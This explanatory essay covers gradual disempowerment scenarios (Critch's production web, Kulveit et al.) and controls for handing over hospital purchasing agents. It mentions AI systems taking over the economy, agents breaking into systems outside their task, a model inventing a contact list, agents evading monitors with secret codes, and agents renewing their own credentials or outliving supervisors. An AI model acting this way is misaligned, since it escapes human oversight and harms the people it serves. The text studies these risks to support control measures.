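A contractor that can stop its agents safely may still lose business by doing so. Suppose it suspends them for a month to find out why they hoard infusion bags, and its staff place orders by telephone in the meantime. Orders take longer and cost more, and when the contract comes up for renewal, the hospital group chooses a rival that kept its agents running. The hospitals now have a new operator, but their purchasing runs with as little human checking as before.

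### Processes that outlast their participants

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) named such processes "robust agent-agnostic processes" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A process is robust if it continues when somebody disturbs one participant, and agent-agnostic if it matters little who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the route, but who is in front may change along the way. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to stop one member from going.

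Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, says that roles and market structure explain such a process better than the choices of particular firms do. In the purchasing example, the hospitals' wish for fast, cheap orders and the presence of a rival, rather than the contractor's character, explain the result.

Critch describes competition as a control loop that nobody operates. A company that automates less falls behind, and then either automates more or loses its customers to companies that already have. He warns against treating the process itself as an agent. He also does not think all such processes are bad, and supports a proposal for companies to compete at supplying good regulation.

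### The production web

Critch illustrates the danger with a story in which competition gradually removes people from the economy:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, and managers soon let these direct their staff.
2. Companies that automate few of their decisions fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate more.
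3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One company adds an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payments.
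5. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks slow down their deals, and regulators lose the payment records they need for audits. Board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them, and low prices make it hard to prove harm in court.
6. People realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

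Other versions change who does what but reach the same outcome. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries give way.

Critch wrote the stories to turn out this way, so they illustrate what he means by a robust process but don't show how likely this one is. Some steps are also much harder to believe than others. Companies already automate to keep up with rivals, but the third step requires robots that can build nearly anything, and the last requires every owner and government to fail to act in time.

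In another of his stories, two countries each promise to destroy the other if their detection systems report an attack, and one system malfunctions. War follows whether the response is automatic or carried out by human officers with instructions to retaliate, so adding people to a process changes little if their instructions leave them nothing to decide.

### Competition and human approval

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more generally that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seeking power. The argument begins with the pressure on firms to delegate. Agents can work without rest and be copied for the cost of computing, while human employees need years of training and employing them involves payroll taxes and safety rules. Firms that expect to automate a task also stop training people for it, which adds to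 the loss of skill among operators.

A small example shows how this pressure works. Two contractors each handle 100,000 hospital orders a month. One requires human approval for large orders and grows by 5% a month, while the other lets its agents decide and grows by 10%. After t months, the slower contractor's share of their joint business is

1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.05)ᵗ).

| Month | Orders, contractor with human approval | Orders, contractor without it | Slower contractor's share |
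|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 12 | 180,000 | 314,000 | 36% |
| 24 | 323,000 | 985,000 | 25% |
| 36 | 579,000 | 3,091,000 | 16% |

Neither contractor changed its policy, but the slower one's market share halved in two years. Its managers might not worry, because their business more than tripled. If they do worry and stop requiring human approval after a year to keep pace, they hold on to 36% of the market, but then no human approves any of the orders.

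The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant and that approval alone explains the difference between them. It also leaves out regulation, costly mistakes and any customers who prefer human approval. Growth of 10% a month more than triples a business each year, which few markets could absorb for long. The result depends heavily on how much approval slows growth. If the careful contractor grew by 9.5% a month, it would still have 47% of the combined business after two years.

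Reliability can also favour the careful firm. Suppose the faster contractor loses half its orders after one failure during the two years. It still finishes with 60% of the two firms' combined business, but two such failures would leave it with only 43%. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested that people could judge AI as they judge airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. He added that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

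Critch accepts that companies wait until a system is reliable enough to use, but he expects them to consider only whether it is reliable enough to benefit themselves, which is a lower standard than keeping people in control. A hospital will leave a contractor whose gloves arrive late, but it has less reason to leave one whose agents harm other hospitals by emptying the regional reserve. The demand for reliability therefore protects human approval best where customers quickly notice mistakes and are harmed by them. Critch also cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards and that its effects are likely to differ between industries.

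### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues think large institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions have needed human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook, they think, because that need has never been absent. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, a share stable for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the shopper has earned some too.

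A government's need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers limits how much it can harm its people. Even a dictator relies on police who might refuse an order. Culture has a similar limit, because a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails.

If AI systems take over most of this work, these reasons to serve people weaken. Earlier machines replaced narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. AI may compete with people in nearly every kind of mental work, so displaced workers might have no comparable tasks to move to. A state funded by taxes on automated companies would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens, and a harmful ideology could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

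The best support for this premise comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can become less dependent on their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the military. But these governments still need human soldiers and officials, so they are better evidence that dependence on people can shrink than that it can disappear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalls while people still do much of the work, they keep much of their influence.

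People could also live on shares in automated companies, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this might not preserve their influence. They cite another writer's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a large part of the economy when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Would loyal agents warn their owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, disputes the part of Critch's story in which the owners lose out. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. In his reply to Critch, he asked why an intent-aligned automated chief executive would not tell the board where events were heading. He argued that if food or oxygen became scarce, agents that served people would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. He therefore thinks the story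 depends on agents that fail their owners, and that aligning each agent with its owner would remove most of the danger.

Critch answered that a board might give up control knowingly. Its regular meetings with the automated executive slow the company down, so it tells the executive to carry on without the meetings. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same. All the boards would prefer to slow down together, but they fail to agree. Christiano replied that an agent that keeps its owner content while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a standard case of misalignment.

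The two disagree partly over the meaning of a word, but also over how much people lose by staying in control. Christiano thinks they lose very little. He imagines an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and an owner who reinvests only 95%. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his point.

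That calculation covers only what people consume. Waiting for human approval can also be expensive, as the long queue for the contractor's five reviewers illustrates. Christiano's objection is strong against the end of the production web scenario, where every company's agents let people die. It is weaker against the earlier steps, in which a board hears an honest warning and decides that the company can't afford to act on it.

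### Could governments stop the process?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can weaken one another's safeguards, so states may fail to restrain companies that cannot restrain themselves. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Some remedies shift the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxes automated companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy goods, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

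Carl Shulman, another researcher who replied to Critch, thinks governments are much stronger than they are in these stories. A few of them hold most of the world's economic and military power, regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction, and have avoided nuclear war. If their own AI advisers honestly forecast a catastrophe, they could together force a slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman adds that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers acted.

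Critch expects each loss of control to be too small to trigger such a response. Kulveit and colleagues add that limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and that the more benefits a limit rules out, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A country that accepts strict limits may also fall behind one that doesn't. They therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and consider international coordination essential.

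Nuclear war is an imperfect precedent for either side. Leaders know what a nuclear attack is and that it could kill them, but there is no particular day on which people start making too few of the decisions. Tobacco is a closer precedent, and many governments eventually restricted it despite the industry's campaign. They acted late, but smokers and voters still had the power to demand change.

### When the loss could not be reversed

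Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Automated companies might outbid them for land and energy, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

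Loss of human control becomes irreversible only if people have no leverage left. As long as companies need human workers, a strike can stop them. If automated companies can repair and expand their own factories, strikes no longer work, and a government would have to shut the companies down by force. That becomes nearly impossible if the population relies on those companies for food and energy, or if AI systems also run the police and the army. In one version of the production web scenario, governments could shut the web down only through a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

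The hospital group is far from this. It can dismiss the contractor, order by telephone and buy from factories that employ people. But it could lose these options one at a time, and no single loss would look like a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's later estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That figure is one researcher's judgement and does not follow from the argument.

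### Whether laboratories could slow down together in 2026

In autumn 2026 the companies that build the most capable models tried to escape the kind of trap Critch describes. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that companies had also privately discussed a new safety body. Huamani and Chan noted that any leading company could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump hindered a joint slowdown.

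On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. Eleven weeks after the September declarations, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress to set rules for everyone, and OpenAI's leaders were calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

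Acting alone, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and barred new frontier models from helping to develop more capable ones for 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports his view that leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. The account also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

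The delay counts against the simplest version of the competition argument, because Anthropic accepted a commercial risk for the sake of safety. It had told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But Tech Trenches also points out that outsiders cannot check the original date or the length of the pause, and that Anthropic kept releasing products. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also did not obviously lose money by being cautious, since its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

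Anthropic hopes that its example will lead competitors to adopt safer practices. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is also pursuing superintelligence, which encourages others to go faster. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the proposed law regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small companies cannot. If he is right, a common speed limit would ease the race between the leaders partly by protecting them from newcomers.

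CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of independent board committees by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones it lists limits how fast the companies may train or release models. The companies had quickly agreed on the need to slow down and on some outside scrutiny, but not on a binding common pace. However, less than three months is a short time to pass a law, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January.

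## Measures that keep control through a change of operator

The hospital group can control how its agents change hands without waiting for new laws, by writing a handover procedure into the contract before the contractor receives any passwords. Many of the parts for such a procedure appear in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. The report matches known failures with possible controls but does not prescribe any, because the right choice depends on how much harm a failure would do and what the control costs.

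### A handover in six steps

The procedure starts with an inventory of every agent, every account it uses and every standing order it has placed with a supplier. Without this inventory, the contractor may stop the agents it knows about while others carry on. This is more likely when agents create their own helpers, because the helpers can keep running unseen after their supervisor stops.

The contractor should compile the inventory from suppliers' records and system logs, and treat the agents' own notes only as leads. The Gradient Institute describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 told another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days, although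 people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The purchasing agents' notes could likewise refer to a supplier account that does not exist.

A fixed form helps here because people notice a blank field more easily than a missing sentence. In *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts*, Tsipursky proposes a document that managers can read without technical help. It lists what an agent may read and change, whom it may contact, how much it may spend, when its credentials expire, and which actions need a named person's approval.

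Each agent needs a named owner at the contractor who answers for its settings and behaviour. Otherwise an alarm may go to a buyer who has left. The owner's name should be linked to an identifier for each running copy of an agent, so that staff can tell which of several identical ordering agents placed an order. Owners may still not give each agent enough attention if they have too many, for example if five people own 400 agents and each answers for 80 on average.

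Next, the contractor replaces every password and access key and cancels the old ones. This keeps the old purchasing department, or anyone who has left it, from directing the agents. Switching one supplier at a time is safer, since cancelling all the old keys before the new ones work would leave the wards without deliveries. Cancellation also has to interrupt work in progress, because an agent that checks its permission only at the start of a long task could go on ordering for days after its authority has ended.

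New keys do not help if one agent can use another's authority. Suppose the forecasting agent may not place orders, but the ordering agent places them whenever the forecasting agent requests them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The Gradient Institute suggests checking at every sensitive action that someone entitled to authorise it has done so, and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

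Before the agents place real orders, the contractor tests them together in conditions that match their new work, including the forty clinics that buy single items. This guards against the mistake of the Ariane engineers, who relied on success in a different setting. The contractor can begin with a few agents and a narrow range of actions in an isolated copy of the system, then introduce faults on purpose. For example, a supplier that confirms orders slowly would have revealed that the agents resend orders.

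Even a long series of tests covers only a small part of what the system might do. Four agents that can each be in ten states have 10,000 joint states, and twelve such agents have a trillion. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. If a failure occurs in one run out of 100, the contractor needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The contractor should rehearse stopping and restarting the agents while the people who used to run them are still available. The rehearsal shows whether helper agents stop when their supervisor does and whether staff can cancel orders already on their way. Before the restart, somebody has to count the stock on the shelves and correct the record, or the agents will reorder what staff have already bought by telephone.

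In the last step, the purchasing department and the contractor run the system jointly, but only the contractor gives instructions. The department's buyers watch and explain what puzzles the contractor's staff, such as why nobody orders anaesthetics on a Friday. This brings out knowledge that nobody had thought to write down.

Joint operation should last until the contractor's staff can do the work. The department can test this by planting known errors among the orders they review. If its own buyers catch 18 of 20 bad orders and the contractor's reviewers catch 11, the buyers should stay. A fixed period is less reliable because one month, for example, has only about a one-in-three chance of including an event that happens once a quarter.

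### Authority that expires

A careful handover can still miss an agent. Expiring authority limits the damage, because the agent loses its access unless a person renews it.

Suppose an agent's credentials expire after 24 hours unless its owner renews them, and she leaves without telling anyone. If she renewed them just before leaving, the agent can act for another 24 hours. If she is equally likely to leave at any point in the cycle, the agent can act for 12 more hours on average. If duplicate orders cost $2,400 an hour, the loss would average $28,800 and could not exceed $57,600.

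Shorter periods limit the damage further but take more work. The last column below assumes a person spends one minute on each renewal, checking that the agent still has an owner and a task.

| Credentials last | Longest time an abandoned agent acts | Average time | Daily renewal work for 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 160 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
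| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 57 minutes |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 13 minutes |

The contractor could renew daily only the 40 agents that can take irreversible actions and renew the other 360 weekly. That would take about an hour and a half a day.

A button that renews all 400 at once would save the time but remove most of the protection. If whoever presses it overlooks an abandoned agent nine times out of ten, that agent would act for nine and a half days on average instead of half a day.

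The limit has no effect if an agent can renew its own credentials, or if two agents can renew each other's. It also fails if the agent uses a buyer's login, because the agent then keeps its access for as long as that login works. An agent in its last hour could also create a helper with a fresh 24-hour credential, and the helper could do the same a day later. To prevent an endless chain, a helper's authority has to end no later than that of the agent that created it. Even then, expiry does not cancel what an agent has already arranged, such as a monthly delivery.

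In an essential service, a lapse can do harm. If staff forget one renewal in 1,000, renewing 400 agents daily causes an accidental lapse every two and a half days on average, while renewing them weekly causes one every two and a half weeks. A hospital can tolerate a late order of gloves, but if it has only six hours' supply of an anaesthetic, it cannot wait for a manager to return from holiday and renew the agent that orders it.

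The contractor can reduce this danger by warning two people well before the deadline. It can also let an agent whose credentials have lapsed order only a single day's usual supply of listed medicines from an approved supplier. An abandoned agent would then place one more order, small enough to be fairly harmless, and staff would have a day to find out what had happened. If a lapse cut off everything, the contractor might respond to the first cancelled operation by making all its credentials last a year.

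### What researchers have measured

The six-step handover is a proposal, but its parts are familiar from computer security and ordinary management. The Gradient Institute states that mature standards already provide the technology for linking agents to accountable people. Having the technology does not show whether those people will still renew agents attentively after two years, and the calculations above depend on whether they do.

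The available measurements mostly concern single safeguards. Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, reports that OpenAI tested its models with the software and standing instructions that normally surround them in ChatGPT. These additions reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task more than 100-fold. The figure is OpenAI's own, reported second-hand, but an effect that large matters for a handover because a contractor that receives the model and writes its own software and instructions may unknowingly discard a safeguard. Krishnan adds that such safeguards would mostly have blocked the attack on Hugging Face, but do not show whether the agents would still have tried it.

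Another common proposal is to have a different model check the agents' work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents that hunted for the imaginary contact list also came from several companies. A second model will catch some errors, but an operator should not treat it as an independent check.

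The evidence for fixed forms is indirect. In a study the institute cites, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, for instance when an agent withheld information or failed to ask for it. That figure doesn't show how many of those failures a fixed form would have prevented.

### Identifying agents across organisations

These controls are easiest to apply when one organisation governs every agent, which the Gradient Institute calls singular governance. The contractor leaves singular governance, perhaps without noticing, as soon as a supplier uses its own agent to reply to the negotiating agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules, but each can stop only its own agents. Open environments have no common authority, so each operator has to distrust unknown agents and verify their claims.

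In a handover under federated governance, outside suppliers have to learn that the contractor now acts for the hospitals and that they should refuse orders from agents the old department still runs. A shared registry could record who operates each agent, on whose behalf and until when. The contractor would then change one entry instead of notifying every supplier. But a usurper who altered that entry could mislead every supplier at once, so a change should need the consent of both the old operator and the hospital group.

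*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions. Official standards are at an early stage. Shapira and colleagues mention that in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative prioritising agent identity, authorisation and security.

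A supplier can use an identifier to find out whom to call when something goes wrong, but the identifier cannot undo a binding order. Once the negotiating agent has committed the hospitals to a purchase, the contractor can reverse it only with the supplier's agreement or through a legal dispute. A cancellation period in the supply contract would help more than any registry.

### Monitored swarms or small ones?

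Some critics doubt that any procedure can keep a large group of agents under human control. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Tom Davenport (2026), who has co-written a book on agents, wants governments to outlaw large swarms. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The researchers behind DeepMind's mathematics experiment would instead keep communication open to inspection. Both sides think agents must be easy to monitor, but Davenport objects that the researchers rely on agents to monitor one another and admit that nobody yet knows how to make this work.

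The number of pairs that can communicate grows much faster than the number of agents, which supports his concern. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while the 1,200 on OpenAI's message board could form 719,400. But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much supervision they need. If each agent took one action a minute and each check took two minutes, as at the contractor, even ten agents would need 20 reviewers. Limiting how many consequential actions agents may take without review would address this problem more directly than limiting the number of agents.

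An operator could also get around a limit on the number of agents by running fewer agents for longer. Anderson cites results from Anthropic which suggest that swarms find about as many security flaws as single agents that process the same amount of text. But he also reports that OpenAI's agents used attack methods they had read about on their message board, and might have failed without those methods. This suggests that what agents can tell one another matters at least as much as how many there are.

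Cutting off communication is hard to sustain, since new agents may open another channel, as they did on OpenAI's systems. Monitoring the channels is also difficult, because people cannot read tens of thousands of messages in time and need other AI systems to select what they see. The Gradient Institute warns that monitoring may also push agents towards secret codes if the monitor's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives. It suggests keeping the monitor's scores out of the agents' training. Software that rewords each message before passing it on can block many hidden signals, but not all.

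A ban would also give up benefits. Anthropic finds simple swarms useful for problems that divide easily into parallel parts. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Davenport concedes that this was impressive, but points out that OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had used a researcher's private data. Most operators would lose much less at present. The companies that the Gradient Institute consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose.

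Enforcement is a greater obstacle. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* warns that a swarm could combine models from different developers and run on dozens of cloud services, which would make it extremely difficult to dismantle. It also reports encounters with people who say they intend to release self-sustaining swarms. A ban probably wouldn't stop these people, though it would restrain the contractor.

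*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the problem of partial restraint with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time. They want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in each model's behaviour, because any shared environment will include some badly behaved agents.

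The story is an analogy, but its lesson applies to the regional reserve of infusion bags. If the warehouse itself enforces the limit of 75 boxes per hospital, the reserve lasts however many agents ask and whether or not they are honest. For dangers that nobody can prevent with a built-in limit like this, such as attacks on other companies' computers, a temporary limit on large swarms is a reasonable precaution. Operators could raise that limit as they show that their monitors catch planted faults.

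### Who answers for the agents after the handover

A contract can divide responsibility between the hospital group and the contractor. In the European Union, some duties will come from the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Its most detailed requirements concern high-risk systems, such as those that set priorities among emergency patients. Buying gloves probably does not count. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. In the purchasing example, the firm is the provider and the contractor becomes a deployer. Three articles matter most when a high-risk system changes hands:

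- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and bring it to a safe halt.
- Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.
- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

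A change of operator does not by itself make the contractor a provider. But if the contractor adapted the purchasing agents to rank emergency patients, it would take over the provider's duties, including design duties. The firm would then normally have to give the contractor information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

These duties have been postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A hospital group that hands over a high-risk system in December 2026 has to write equivalent duties into the contract if it wants them to apply from the start.

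Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne University and former director of its robotics institute, considers the Act robust enough to deal with agents. But in an interview with the French telecoms company Orange, he said that designers control the whole system while users control only how they use it, yet users may bear the responsibility when something goes wrong. He also said that only designers can build some of the safeguards the Act requires. The contractor can appoint a well-trained supervisor, but that person cannot stop the agents safely if the firm that designed them never built a way to do it.

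Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone has acted reasonably. Digi24's *Pe internet crește ceva nou. Cine răspunde pentru agenții AI?*, a Romanian opinion piece, describes a hypothetical furniture factory whose purchasing agent has to cut the cost of wood by 10%. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, and a bank's agent prepares the payment. Within seconds, the three complete a transaction that no person has seen as a whole. The Gradient Institute calls the cause of harm "diffuse" when it arises from many individually reasonable actions, and in such cases even a perfect log contains no decisive mistake.

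A rule based on fault holds liable whoever could have foreseen and prevented the harm, but none of the twelve hospitals that emptied the regional reserve knew what the others were ordering. Suppose the law instead split a loss of $120,000 equally among them. Each hospital would pay $10,000 whether it had ordered 80 boxes or 40, so it would have little reason to order less.

The institute suggests assigning accountability in advance to particular roles, such as the system's owner or whoever approves its use, so that it does not depend on finding someone to blame afterwards. The health authority could make one manager answerable for the reserve and give that manager the power to see every order and refuse any of them. Without that power, the manager would be in as bad a position as the users Chatila describes.
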